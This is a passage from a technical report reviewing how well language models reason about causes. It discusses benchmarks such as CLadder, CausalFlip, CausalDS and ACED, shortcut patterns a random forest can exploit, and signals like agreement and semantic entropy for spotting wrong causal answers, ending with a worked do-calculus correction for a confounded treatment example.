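Corr2Cause, another test by Jin and colleagues, describes only which variables are correlated and asks whether a causal conclusion follows. The variables are letters, so there are no facts about them to remember. Suppose that A and B are each correlated with C but not with each other, and that no unlisted variable affects any of them. If C caused both A and B, or lay between them in a chain, A and B would normally be correlated too. The only graph left is a collider, with arrows from A and B to C, so A causes C. Suppose instead that A and B are correlated with each other, but not among cases with the same value of C. Then C could cause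 both, or it could lie between them in a chain running in either direction. A causes C in only one of these three graphs, so the conclusion doesn't follow.

Scores on CLadder have risen substantially. In the original tests, where guessing would get about 50%, GPT-4 got 62.0% right, or 70.4% when prompted to identify the graph, name the type of question and work through the calculation. *From Causal Parrots to Causal Prophets* (Shrestha, Malberg and Groh, 2025) tested 13 later models on 1,000 problems with ordinary names, and DeepSeek R1 reached 89.1% without a special prompt. *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (Clarke, Karn and colleagues, October 2026) reported 94.7% for GPT-5.5 when it could reason before answering.

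GPT-5.5 hardly depended on the names. It scored 94.1% on Jin and colleagues' nonsense problems and 95.2% on those that contradict common sense. Remembered facts can't explain these scores, because they are useless for the nonsense problems and misleading for the others. The models that Yu and Zhou tested did worse without the real names, but they couldn't write out their working.

### New texts and stories that defy common sense

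Another way to limit recall is to use texts written after the models' training. *Unveiling Causal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) describes CausalProbe-2024, a set of questions based on such texts. Each question has one right answer in the easy and hard versions, while the number of right answers varies in a third version. The models did significantly worse on CausalProbe-2024 than on older causal tests, and the paper attributes their success on the older tests mainly to knowledge from their training data.

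The drop may also have occurred because the new questions are harder, since CausalProbe-2024 differs from the older tests in its questions as well as its date. GPT-4's lower accuracy on the newer events in CRAB is better evidence of recall, because the questions about older and newer events had the same form. But the newer stories may also have been harder to follow, and even a good reasoner will do better on a familiar subject.

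*LLMs Struggle to Balance Reasoning and World Knowledge in Causal Narrative Understanding* (Yamin, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) tests how language models respond when a text contradicts what they have memorized. In one story, a stressful job causes a woman to lose sleep, the lack of sleep makes her unusually cheerful, and her cheerfulness improves her thinking. The researchers asked whether one event led to another according to the story, so the right answer for the job and her cheerfulness is yes. The stories were clear enough for people, since graduate students who saw only the text recovered the right order of events in over 98% of a sample of 150.

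GPT-4o did well on stories that matched common knowledge and badly on stories like this one. Asking it to reason step by step did not solve the problem. But when the researchers asked it to write out the whole causal graph of a story, the graph was usually right. A simple program that followed the arrows in that graph did far better than GPT-4o did from the story alone. The advantage disappeared when GPT-4o itself answered using both its graph and the story.

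So GPT-4o could extract the causal structure but often didn't use it, which means a low score on these stories doesn't show that a model can't follow an unfamiliar causal argument. The practical danger is that a user who describes an unusual situation may get an answer about the usual one. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and GPT-5.5's score on CLadder problems that contradict common sense suggests that newer models handle this conflict better, although those problems state the causal graph plainly and a story does not.

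### Similar questions with opposite answers

A model can also answer a question by recalling the answer to a similar one. In *CausalFlip* (2026), Wang, Zhu and Li tried to prevent this by pairing similar questions that have opposite answers. In one pair, the answer to "Will the increase of umbrella sales cause traffic jams during monsoon season?" is no, and the answer to "Will monsoon season cause the increase of umbrella sales and traffic jams?" is yes. The researchers put one question from each pair in the training set and the other in the test set. A model that matches a test question to the most similar training question will copy the wrong answer.

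A model can't infer the answer from the form of the question either, because another pair uses the same two sentence patterns with the answers reversed. That pair is about typing practice, typing speed and a city's budget week. Typing practice increases typing speed whatever week it is, and budget week causes neither.

Models trained only on questions and answers did poorly. Training on written reasoning steps helped, but irrelevant text placed before the steps made those models much less accurate. The most robust method gradually removed the written steps during training, so the model had to do more of the reasoning internally. These results concern training methods and are weak evidence of how well a commercial chatbot reasons.

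Models could also answer CausalFlip's questions through the kind of recall that Zečević and colleagues describe. The questions don't state the causal graph, so a model has to know already, for example, that monsoons increase umbrella sales. A model that has memorized enough causal facts could get every question right. CausalFlip rules out copying from similar questions but not the use of remembered facts about the variables, which CLadder's nonsense problems rule out.

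### What a question generator gives away

A program can generate new questions that no model can have memorised, but a model may still answer them through shortcuts instead of causal reasoning. Clarke and colleagues used CLadder's own program to generate 9,866 new questions and found that many had shortcuts.

For example, a question about the effect of an intervention may include as many as seven probabilities, but comparing the first two is nearly always enough to answer it. In the treatment problem above, the first two are the recovery rates, 80% without treatment and 90% with it. A model that compared only those rates would correctly answer yes without using the graph, the severe cases or the doctors' decisions.

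To test how well such shortcuts work, the researchers trained a random forest, a simple classifier that combines many small decision rules. It used only superficial features of each question, such as its length, whether it contained words such as "increase", and which of the first two probabilities was larger. It answered 87% of the questions correctly. Four open language models, most of which initially scored near chance, all scored above 94% after training on 16,000 CLadder questions.

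Clarke and colleagues also removed the causal graph, the background conditions or both from the questions, and five leading models lost only 0.6 to 4.2 points. When the researchers removed some or all of the probabilities, which made the calculation impossible, the models still scored 11 to 21 points above chance. Clarke and colleagues conclude that the models have probably learned CLadder's patterns from copies of its questions online. Shrestha and colleagues had found no sign that the models they tested had memorised CLadder questions, but a model can learn a pattern without remembering any particular question.

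The evidence that shortcuts exist is strong. The evidence that leading models rely on them is weaker, partly because the models' strengths don't match those of the random forest:

| Type of question | Random forest | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of an intervention | 96.8% | 99.6% | 99.6% | 99.1% |
| What would have happened, under fixed rules | 48.6% | 88.9% | 94.0% | 93.4% |
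| Collider bias | 100% | 58.6% | 94.5% | 69.7% |
| All questions | 86.8% | 91.7% | 94.7% | 93.5% |

The three GPT models, which could reason before answering, did very well on the what-would-have-happened questions, where the superficial features did not help the random forest at all. But GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.6 Sol often got the collider questions wrong, even though these follow the easiest pattern in CLadder to learn. Collider questions ask, in effect, whether rain affects the sprinkler if the two are correlated on nights when the lawn is wet. The answer is always no, or yes if the question contains "not". If the two models had learned CLadder's patterns from its published questions, they should have learned this one first.

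The results for incomplete questions also have a less worrying explanation. If a problem gives recovery rates for each combination of severity and treatment, a good reasoner can guess most of the graph from the list of probabilities. The answers to some questions, such as the collider questions, don't depend on the probabilities. When the probabilities are missing and the names are ordinary, a model can also rely on what it knows about the world, which is the kind of recall that Zečević and colleagues describe.

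Another experiment showed that small changes to a question could reverse an answer. GPT-5.2 got one question right every time, but almost never after the researchers removed "hard" from "hard-working". It got a nearly identical question right only 8% of the time. On this type of question, GPT-5.2 scored 74.9% without reasoning and 99.1% with it. The experiment appears to have used GPT-5.2 without reasoning, so the model might not have this weakness when it reasons.

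On CounterBench, a separate test of what-if questions with abstract names, every commercial model scored between 48.6% and 52.2%, no better than guessing, while the random forest scored 79.1%. Clarke and colleagues take this as evidence that success on CLadder doesn't carry over to other tests. Oddly, though, GPT-3.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, released years apart, did equally badly, and reasoning made no difference. The prompt asked for a one-word answer, and a problem with the prompt, the scoring or the answer key could also produce such similar scores.

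Clarke and colleagues recommend keeping a test's generator and questions private, or at least reporting how well a simple model does after training on the public questions. The second suggestion takes little effort and would improve most causal benchmarks. A random forest can match an 87% score on CLadder, so that score alone doesn't show causal reasoning.

### Giving models data to analyse

In most real problems, the analyst doesn't start with exact probabilities. *CausalDS* (Leban, Saarinen and Sun, 2026) gives language models a story, a table of data and a computer to run code on. A hidden causal model generates the data, so the researchers know the right answers. The tables often contain noisy measurements instead of the variables themselves.

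In one story, a subsidy encourages farmers to irrigate their fields, and irrigation increases soil erosion. How easily water passes through the soil affects both the decision to irrigate and the erosion, but nobody has measured it, so simply comparing irrigated and unirrigated fields would be misleading. The subsidy is what statisticians call an instrument, because it affects erosion only through irrigation. With further assumptions, an analyst can use it to estimate how much irrigation increases erosion on the farms of those whose decision depended on the subsidy. The graph and data alone don't determine the average effect across all farms, and a model asked for that average should say so.

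All 12 models recovered the graph from the story almost perfectly. They differed much more in recognising when an effect could not be calculated. Their most common reasoning error was claiming that such an effect could be calculated, usually because the story contained an instrument. Even models that answered nearly all the answerable questions declined only about half of the unanswerable ones.

GPT-6 Astra did best on questions with a definite answer, including those where the right answer was to decline. It got 96.1% of them right on a 100-task exam designed to resemble real datasets, and 90.4% on a harder 200-task exam. Claude Fable 5.1 was second on the harder exam with 85.4%. On an overall score that also counts numerical errors, GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, ranked first on the harder exam and GPT-6 Astra ranked fourth. GPT-6 Astra's estimates were good but overconfident. Overconfidence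 was common across the models. Their 95% ranges contained the true effect less than 95% of the time, and in three quarters of the misses, the range was in the right place but too narrow.

Recall seems to play little part in these results. The researchers tested some of the same hidden models with different stories and variable names, and the scores were stable. However, they have published the program that generates the tasks, so future language models could learn its patterns, as earlier ones may have learned CLadder's.

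### Letting models choose their own experiments

*CausalDS* supplies the data, while *ACED* (Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can decide which data to collect. In the harder part, ACED-Repair, the output of a system such as a greenhouse or data centre has fallen. The model can adjust about 25 controls and run up to 15 experiments before recommending a fix. The names and units are realistic, but a program assigns each control's role at random, so knowing about real greenhouses is little help.

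The researchers accept an answer only if the fix recovers at least 90% of the best possible improvement and the model's explanation of the fault is mostly right. GPT-6 Astra met both conditions in 43% of cases, GPT-6.1 Sol in 32% and Claude Opus 5.5 in 17%. None of the open-weight models reached 4%.

Chen and colleagues found that the two GPT-6 models tested the right controls in the right direction about 90% of the time, but tried a working fix in only about half of their investigations. In the rest, they usually missed the right dose or a second control. Agents that tried a working fix nearly always recommended it. No model solved more than 6% of cases with two independent causes, or of cases where a treatment helped one group and harmed another.

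Some of these failures have little to do with causal reasoning, because the models saw only the latest result and their own notes at each step. When GPT-6 Astra could see the whole history, its acceptance rate rose from 41% to 56%. Success doesn't clearly prove causal reasoning either. A short script that ranked the controls by their correlation with the output and then tested them found a working fix in 51% of cases, compared with 53% for GPT-6 Astra. The script was poor at explaining the fault, so it is worth grading the explanation as well.

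The other part, ACED-Query, names the causal question and lets the model gather evidence to answer it. Claude Opus 5.5 got 94% right on the main tasks, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which almost never succeeded on ACED-Repair, got 90%. GPT-6 Astra scored between 41% and 77%, depending on the software that organised its work. Models that saw no data still got 38% to 58% right on a larger set of similar tasks, so part of a score on ACED-Query may reflect common knowledge or clues in the wording. This is much less likely on ACED-Repair because its roles are random.

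At the other extreme, some questions have no hidden model to discover, such as what would have happened if smartphones had never caught on. *The Illusion of What If* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) collects 220 of these in a test called WhatIfBench. GPT-5.5 had the best score, 64.6%. Because the questions have no known answers, another OpenAI model, GPT-5.4, graded whether each response covered the important mechanisms and whether its causal steps were coherent. The score therefore measures the quality of the explanations as graded by GPT-5.4, and doesn't show whether GPT-5.5 was right about the world.

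The table shows how differently these tests establish the right answer. "Same" means that the first published results are also the latest.

| Benchmark | What it asks | How the answer is known | First score | Latest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tübingen pairs | Which of two named variables is the cause | Established facts | 83% (best statistical method) | 97% (OpenAI models, 2023) |
| CLadder | Yes-or-no questions about a stated causal model | Calculation | 62.0% (GPT-4, 2023) | 94.7% (GPT-5.5, 2026) |
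| CausalDS, harder exam | Questions about a story and its data | Hidden causal model | 90.4% (GPT-6 Astra, 2026) | Same |
| ACED-Repair | Find and explain a fault by experiment | Simulation of the proposed fix | 43% (GPT-6 Astra, 2026) | Same |
| WhatIfBench | Open what-if questions | Grading by GPT-5.4 | 64.6% (GPT-5.5, 2026) | Same |

### Does training on causal problems help elsewhere?

If models can learn a test's patterns, training them on causal problems might improve their scores without improving their reasoning. This seems to have happened with the Corr2Cause benchmark. According to *Causality for Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, training on Corr2Cause problems raised models' scores, but the models failed to apply what they had learned beyond the patterns in the training data.

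Clarke and colleagues found more transfer with CLadder. After training on 4,000 CLadder questions, the four open models scored between 59% and 72% on CounterBench, up from chance. But the random forest, also trained on CLadder, scored even higher without reasoning about causes. The language models may have learned the same superficial patterns and applied them to CounterBench.

In *CauSim*, Astorga, Kriz and van der Schaar (2026) provide better evidence that some of the improvement is real. They had GPT-5 write causal models as short computer programs, adding one variable at a time. Running a program gives the right answer to any question about an intervention or a counterfactual. They then trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, on its own correct solutions, starting with programs of two variables and working up to eight. The variables had meaningless four-letter names. An answer was correct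 only if the model predicted every variable in the program, so it could not succeed by guessing yes or no.

| Model | Nonsense names | Medical names |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, before training | 14.7% | 18.3% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, after training | 39.2% | 31.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, no causal training | 22.5% | 28.9% |
| Qwen3-4B, no causal training | 25.8% | 39.6% |
| GPT-5.5, no causal training | 44.7% | 60.9% |

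Training improved Qwen2.5-3B by 24.5 points on new programs of the kind it was trained on and by 12.8 points on medical programs, which were not in its training data, so about half of the gain carried over. The trained model also did better on medical problems written in ordinary language and on problems that other researchers had built from school mathematics and small probability networks. The shortcuts a random forest uses would be unlikely to work on all of these.

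The models without causal training all did better with medical names than with nonsense ones. They may have been using medical knowledge, but the medical programs may also have been simpler. After causal training, Qwen2.5-3B did better with the nonsense names, but on the medical programs it was still behind Qwen3-4B, a slightly larger and newer model without this training.

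## Can confidence or agreement reveal a wrong causal answer?

Someone who asks a model why a company lost a contract doesn't have a benchmark's answer key, but they can still look at how sure the model seems, or ask again and see whether the answer changes.

Researchers use four signals of confidence or agreement. Suppose a model is asked whether exposure to a virus directly causes a positive test. Stated confidence is the number the model writes when asked how sure it is, as in "Yes, 90%". Token probability is based on the probabilities the model gives to possible next words. If "yes" has a probability of 0.60 and "no" has 0.20, the confidence in "yes" is 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.20) = 0.75. Cross-prompt agreement is the share of differently designed prompts that lead to the same answer, so four yeses out of five give 0.8. Cross-model agreement is the share of models that give the same answer to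 one prompt.

### 2.5 million questions about direct links

Kumar, Adl Zarabi and colleagues (2026), in *From Causal Plausibility to Causal Reliability*, compared all four signals on causal questions. They asked 12 open-weight models whether the first variable directly causes the second, for each of the 41,354 ordered pairs of variables in six published causal graphs. Seven of the models have 4 to 14 billion parameters, and five have 31 to 72 billion. Each question was asked in five prompt styles: variable names only, names with definitions, definitions with a request for reasoning, five worked examples, and worked examples with reasoning. This took about 2.5 million queries.

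These are the average results for the five larger models:

| Graph | Variables | Pairs with a direct link | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AsiaM (lung disease) | 7 | 19.0% | 60.8% | 83.0% |
| River Status (ecology) | 15 | 11.9% | 21.6% | 59.7% |
| COVID (vaccine risks and benefits) | 20 | 6.8% | 41.2% | 54.5% |
| Coal Gasifier (industrial risk) | 39 | 2.6% | 6.9% | 50.5% |
| Hepar2 (liver disease) | 70 | 2.5% | 8.6% | 59.3% |
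| Munin1 (nerve and muscle tests) | 186 | 0.8% | 1.8% | 48.0% |

The models found about half or more of the real links but also reported many false ones, as GPT-4 did with news events. Answering "yes" at random would give a precision equal to the share of pairs that have a link, so the models' precision on Munin1 was only about twice that of guessing.

Kumar and colleagues sorted the absent links into three kinds. If viral exposure leads to infection, which leads to a positive test, then a link from exposure to the test is indirect, and a link from the test to infection is reversed. All remaining pairs without a direct link are "other".

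| Type of absent link | Queries | Answered "yes" | Share of those with stated confidence of 80 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect | 161,520 | 40.0% | 80.8% |
| Reversed | 29,559 | 36.0% | 84.6% |
| Other | 2,256,303 | 28.2% | 78.4% |

The higher rates for indirect and reversed links suggest that models often recognise that two variables are causally related but mistake an indirect link for a direct one or get the direction wrong. Munin1 supplies 83% of the pairs and so dominates these totals, but the rate for indirect links was higher than for "other" pairs on all six graphs, and the rate for reversed links was higher on five. "Other" pairs still account for 89% of the false links because they are so common.

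With worked examples and reasoning in the prompt, the models reported a false link with a confidence of at least 80 for 42.5% of the "other" pairs, compared with 9.5% when the prompt gave only the names. The examples may partly explain the difference, since three of the five had the answer "yes" and all five stated a confidence between 88% and 98%.

### What counted as direct?

Whether a link is direct depends on the other variables in the graph. The prompts described only the general subject and the two variables in question, so a model could not always determine whether the link between them was direct.

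The prompts' wording made this worse. The question was "does A cause B?", and the word "directly" appeared only in the request for a confidence score. The instructions in the two prompts with reasoning didn't include the word at all. Exposure causes positive tests, so "yes" is a correct answer to the question as written. The 40.0% rate for indirect links is therefore weak evidence of faulty causal judgment. The 36.0% rate for reversed links is stronger evidence, because a positive test doesn't cause an infection whichever variables the graph includes.

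Some of the "false" links may also be real. Each subject has only one published graph, which reflects its makers' choices about what to include, and Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that they can't show that every extra link is wrong.

They also tried a clearer question on four of the models and four of the graphs, with three possible answers: A directly causes B, B directly causes A, or neither. A model could no longer say yes to both directions, as it could when asked about each separately. F1, which combines precision and recall, rose for three of the four models, but only Gemma 4 31B also produced graphs closer to the published ones, and its F1 barely changed.

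Llama 3.3 70B found 79.5% of the real links with the new question, up from 7.6%. But on Munin1 it also reported a link for 91.0% of the pairs that had none, compared with 13.2% for Phi-4, a smaller model, so the original question can't fully explain the over-reporting. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3-4B never correctly identified a link from B to A on Munin1, so the order of the variables probably affected their answers, much as word order did in the rewording tests.

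Memorization may have helped the models on one graph, AsiaM. Kumar and colleagues gave each model the citation for a graph and a description of its subject, then asked it to list the variables. Five models listed AsiaM's variables accurately enough to suggest that they had memorized it, but none did so for the other graphs. Llama 3.3 70B also reproduced AsiaM's eight links with one mistake. The larger models scored best on AsiaM, so that score may partly reflect memorization. The low precision on the other five graphs is harder to dismiss.

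### Which signal separates right answers from wrong ones?

Kumar and colleagues compared the signals using AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. If two right answers have confidences of 90 and 60, and two wrong ones have 80 and 50, the right answer has the higher confidence in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. A useless signal scores about 0.5, and a score below 0.5 means that wrong answers tend to have higher confidence.

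The gaps in the table are the square roots of the published calibration errors, which average the squared difference between confidence and accuracy.

| Signal | AUROC, smaller models | AUROC, larger models | Typical gap between confidence and accuracy, larger models | Accuracy, larger models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-prompt agreement | 0.661 | 0.772 | 13 points | 82.0% |
| Cross-model agreement | 0.692 | 0.704 | 15 points | 82.2% |
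| Token probability | 0.611 | 0.582 | 47 points | 62.0% |
| Stated confidence | 0.358 | 0.448 | 45 points | 79.4% |

Both kinds of agreement did better than the other two signals, but none of the differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. We can infer little about the signals from this, because no difference could have reached significance with only six graphs. The lowest p-value the test can produce is 2/2⁶, about 0.031, which the correction for six comparisons raises to 0.1875. For the larger models, cross-prompt agreement had a higher AUROC than stated confidence and token probability on all six graphs, which is as strong a result as the test allows.

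The scoring method may partly explain why stated confidence scored poorly. Three of the prompts asked for the confidence "that A directly causes B", but the researchers treated the number as confidence in the answer. If a model replies "No, 5%", the 5% may be the chance of a direct link. The scoring would count this reply as a "no" with almost no confidence, even though it is a firm and probably correct answer.

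Gemma 4 31B's results fit this explanation. On Munin1, with names only, its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.013. Chance is 0.5, so a score this low means that wrong answers almost always received higher confidence than right ones. With the prompt that included definitions and reasoning, which asked simply for "confidence", the AUROC on the same graph was 0.871.

All five larger models had a higher average AUROC across the six graphs with that prompt than with definitions alone. Gemma 4 31B rose from 0.61 to 0.87 and Llama 3.3 70B from 0.28 to 0.65. The wording doesn't explain everything, because the reasoning may also have helped and Qwen3-32B reached only 0.35. Gemma 4 31B's 0.87 is higher than the 0.71 for its cross-prompt agreement, so stated confidence can be the better signal for some models. The finding about overconfident false links doesn't depend on the scoring, because the two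 readings of the number are the same for a "yes" answer.

The token probabilities have a similar problem. With the prompt for definitions and reasoning, the calibration errors of Gemma 4 31B and Qwen2.5-72B exactly match those of a model that gives "yes" a probability of nearly 1 for every pair, yet both models often wrote "no". The software may have read the probabilities at the wrong point in the reply, so these results are weak evidence against token probability in general.

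Better calibration doesn't necessarily make a model's confidence more useful for spotting wrong answers. Kumar and colleagues used a standard mathematical adjustment to make Gemma 4 31B's token probabilities less extreme. The adjusted probabilities were closer to the model's accuracy, but their order didn't change, so the AUROC stayed almost the same. In Lithgow-Serrano and colleagues' test on scientific sentences, the most accurate model, Qwen-7B, was usually more than 95% confident but right only 32.8% of the time. Models that were close to guessing mostly gave confidences of 30% to 35%, so they were better calibrated, but their confidence was no help in deciding which answers to trust.

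None of these tests covered the leading closed models, although GPT-6 Astra was also overconfident in Leban and colleagues' work with data tables.

### Filtering links by agreement

A signal with an AUROC of 0.772 is less useful for finding real links than the score suggests. Most pairs have no direct link, so "no" is usually right and "yes" is usually wrong. A signal can get a good AUROC by being higher for "no" answers than for "yes" answers, even if it can't tell which of the reported links are real. A program that answered "no" to every question would have found no links, yet it would have been right 92.7% of the time on average, better than any method in the table.

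Precision better shows what a user gains. For the larger models, Kumar and colleagues kept only links with a cross-prompt agreement of at least 0.8 ("yes" on at least four of the five prompts). This removed 44.7% of the reported links but raised precision only from 0.250 to 0.331, so about two thirds of the remaining links were still false. F1 hardly changed (0.314 to 0.310), because the filter also removed real links.

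The filter would have worked much better if errors had been independent across prompts. Suppose a model reports 30% of absent links under each prompt. With independent errors, it would answer "yes" to at least three of the five prompts for 16% of absent links, and to at least four for only 3%. Requiring a fourth "yes" would then remove about four fifths of the false links. Kumar and colleagues' average figures imply that the filter removed only about half, and that many errors therefore recurred across prompts.

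That is not surprising, because the same model answered every prompt. Using several models helps only as far as their errors differ. The five larger models included two from the Llama family and two from the Qwen family, and even models from different companies learn from much of the same public text. If that text often claims that a useless herbal remedy cures headaches, every model may repeat the claim, whatever the prompt. Checking for agreement can therefore reveal errors that vary between attempts, but not errors that all the attempts share.

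### Semantic entropy

Counting matching answers is easy when the only options are "yes" and "no". For open questions, researchers use semantic entropy, which measures how widely a model's answers differ in meaning. A program asks the same question several times with some randomness and groups answers that mean the same thing. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, which a separate language model usually judges. The simple version in *HalluScan* (2026), a benchmark for hallucination detectors, then calculates

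H = −Σ *p*ₖ ln *p*ₖ,

where *p*ₖ is the share of answers in group *k*. Another benchmark, *OpenHalDet* (2026), also takes account of how probable the model found each answer.

Suppose a manager asks ten times why the company lost a contract. Seven answers blame the late delivery in various words, two blame the price and one blames a rival's offer. The semantic entropy is

−(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23 = 0.80 nats,

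where a nat is the unit that goes with natural logarithms. Ten answers with ten different meanings would give 2.30. Ten answers that all blame the delivery would give zero, even if the customer had signed with the rival before the delivery was due.

Causal claims need to be grouped carefully. "The delay caused the loss" implies "the delay contributed to the loss", but the reverse doesn't hold, so a program that requires each answer to imply the other would put them in different groups. The entropy would then rise because the answers disagree about strength, even though they all name the same cause.

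Batool, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Schema-Guided LLM Verification and Conflict Resolution ...*, applied semantic entropy to causal links. They asked GPT-4o ten times whether each possible link was plausible, then grouped the responses by meaning, including their one-sentence explanations. Ten yeses could therefore have high entropy if they described different mechanisms. Separately, they used a statistical method to build a graph from data. Where it disagreed with GPT-4o's graph, they resolved the conflict with a combined score that gave GPT-4o's opinion less weight when its entropy was high.

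Without the entropy adjustment, F1 fell from 0.881 to 0.741 on a graph about Alzheimer's disease and from 0.805 to 0.783 on one about cerebral palsy. That is about four more wrong or missing links on the first graph and two on the second. The adjustment seems to have helped, but two small graphs are not much evidence. The test also doesn't show how often high entropy marked a wrong link, which someone using it to detect errors would need to know. GPT-4o answered at a temperature of 0.1, which allows little variation, so even its mistakes may often have had low entropy.

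False claims can also be harder to detect when they follow other false claims in a long answer. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) measured semantic entropy on false claims in long factual answers by four small Qwen3 models. Entropy was 28% to 34% lower for false claims that directly followed another false claim than for the first one in a run, although the later ones were nearly four times as common. This is probably because a model generates each claim to fit what it has already written, so an earlier false claim leaves less uncertainty about the next. The test didn't cover causal questions, but entropy could easily fall in the same way after an explanation begins with the wrong cause.

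### Detectors built for other kinds of error

Some newer detectors combine several signals. Li, Magesh and Veeravalli (2025), in *Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing*, use semantic entropy alongside other measures of how much sampled answers differ. Their method compares each score with the scores for a set of questions that the model is known to answer correctly. The p-value is

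(1 + number of those questions with a score at least as high) / (1 + number of those questions).

If 9 of 999 correctly answered questions have an entropy at least as high as the new question's, the p-value is 10/1,000, or 0.01.

The user chooses how often the detector may wrongly flag a good answer. With a limit of 10% and four scores, the detector flags an answer if the lowest p-value is below about 0.012, the two lowest are both below 0.024, the three lowest are all below 0.036, or all four are below 0.048. These thresholds are stricter than 10% because any of the four scores could cause a false alarm.

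Li and colleagues tested the method on general knowledge and reading questions, but not on causal questions. In those tests, it was more consistent across models and datasets than any single score. To get the same limit on false alarms for causal questions, a user would need a set of correctly answered causal questions to compare with. Adding more scores of this type wouldn't expose a mistake that the model makes every time, because they all depend on differences between its answers.

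A detector trained on a model's internal activity could in principle recognise errors that the model repeats every time, because it learns from labelled examples of right and wrong answers. Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *CausalGaze*, trained one for three models with 7 billion parameters each. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that includes common misconceptions, the detector's AUROC was 0.87 to 0.89, compared with 0.62 to 0.66 for semantic entropy.

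CausalGaze uses causal analysis to detect factual errors, such as a wrong name or date, but it doesn't check causal claims. It estimates how much each connection between words inside the network affects the detector's result, then strengthens the important connections and weakens the rest. All four of its test sets contain general factual questions, so a high score doesn't show that it would detect a reversed cause and effect. It also needs access to a model's internal activity, which companies with closed models rarely provide.

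### Checking the model against data

A user who has data can compare the model's answers with a source that doesn't share its training. *CauTion* (Peng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) does this with three statistical algorithms that each build a causal graph from the same data. Where all three agree about a pair of variables, the method accepts their answer. It then asks a language model about up to 30 of these pairs and uses the algorithms' shared answers in place of an answer key. It asks each question about direction twice, swapping the order of the variables, and counts the response only if the two answers match.

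The method estimates accuracy separately for whether a link exists and which way it runs. To set the weight of the language model's vote, it cubes each source's accuracy above the 50% expected from guessing. If the model is right 80% of the time and the algorithms 70%, the model's weight is

0.3³ / (0.3³ + 0.2³) = 0.027 / 0.035 = 0.77.

These weights then help settle the pairs on which the algorithms disagree. On a graph with 76 variables, the result needed 28 corrections to match the true graph, compared with 69 for the next best method that used a language model.

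Unlike repeated questioning, this can expose a model that is consistently wrong about a subject, because the algorithms learn from measurements instead of text. But it measures the model's general reliability and can't show which answers are false. It also assumes that the model is as reliable on disputed pairs as on agreed ones. On the 76-variable graph, the algorithms agreed on 96.6% of pairs and were right on 99.6% of those. But most pairs in a graph of that size have no link, and the disputed ones are probably harder.

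The algorithms can also share an error, particularly when the data leave out a common cause. If nobody recorded the weather, all three could wrongly infer that pool visits cause ice cream sales. A language model that correctly rejected this link would then lose some of its weight.

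## How can the steps of a causal argument be checked?

Someone who can't tell whether a causal conclusion is true may still be able to find a mistake in the argument for it. Suppose a hospital's records show that 58% of treated patients recovered, compared with 72% of untreated ones, and a model concludes that the treatment harms patients. We can list everything this argument relies on, including unstated assumptions, and test each part separately.

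### A treatment that seems to do harm

The hospital also recorded how ill each patient was. These are the figures for 200 patients:

| | Treated | Recovered | Untreated | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild cases | 20 | 18 (90%) | 80 | 64 (80%) |
| Severe cases | 80 | 40 (50%) | 20 | 8 (40%) |
| All patients | 100 | 58 (58%) | 100 | 72 (72%) |

The model's argument has four parts, and each needs a different kind of check:

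| Part | What the argument relies on | Check | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | 58% and 72% recovered | Look at the records | Correct |
| Graph | Nothing affects both treatment and recovery | Find out how doctors chose whom to treat | Wrong, because they mostly treated severe cases |
| Inference | The difference between the groups is the effect of the treatment | Test whether this follows from the graph | Follows from the model's graph, but not from the right one |
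| Arithmetic | 58 − 72 = −14 points | Recalculate | Correct |

The argument fails at the step from "treated patients recovered less often" to "the treatment made recovery less likely". As in the earlier problem about severely ill patients, doctors mostly treated the sickest, so the calculation has to hold the mix of patients fixed, at half mild and half severe:

P(recovery if everyone is treated) = (0.5 × 0.90) + (0.5 × 0.50) = 0.70,

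P(recovery if nobody is treated) = (0.5 × 0.80) + (0.5 × 0.40) = 0.60.

The treatment therefore raises the chance of recovery by 10 points.

This correction assumes that, among equally ill patients, nothing else affected both who got the treatment and who recovered. If doctors also favoured younger patients, some of the 10 points might be due to age.

Severity must also come before the treatment. Suppose doctors had chosen patients by coin toss, staff had recorded severity a week later, and the treatment itself had made mild cases severe. Adjusting for severity would then hide the harm, and the model's −14 points would be the right answer. The numbers in the table would be the same either way, so recalculating can't check the order, and someone has to find out when staff recorded severity.

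### Deriving the correction with do-calculus

Computer scientists write P(recovery | treated) for the chance of recovery among patients who happened to get the treatment, and P(recovery | do(treated)) for the chance if someone intervened and treated everyone. Do-calculus, which Judea Pearl introduced in 1995, is a set of three rules for converting between the two kinds of expression:

- Rule 1 adds or drops an observation that tells us nothing more about the outcome.
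- Rule 2 replaces an intervention with an observation when the two variables have no connection except through the intervention's own effects.
- Rule 3 adds or drops an intervention that has no effect on the outcome.

The causal graph determines when each rule applies. With T for treatment, R for recovery and S for severity, the correction above takes three steps:

P(R | do(T)) = Σ P(R | do(T), S) × P(S | do(T))

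= Σ P(R | do(T), S) × P(S)

= Σ P(R | T, S) × P(S).

The sums run over mild and severe cases. The first line follows from ordinary probability. The second uses Rule 3, which applies because the treatment doesn't change how ill patients were beforehand. The third uses Rule 2. To test whether Rule 2 applies, we delete the arrows that leave the treatment and see whether treatment and recovery are still connected. Severity still connects them, but comparing patients of equal severity blocks that connection. The model's argument amounts to P(R | do(T)) = P(R | T), which fails the test because it uses Rule 2 without holding severity fixed.

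### Software that checks derivations

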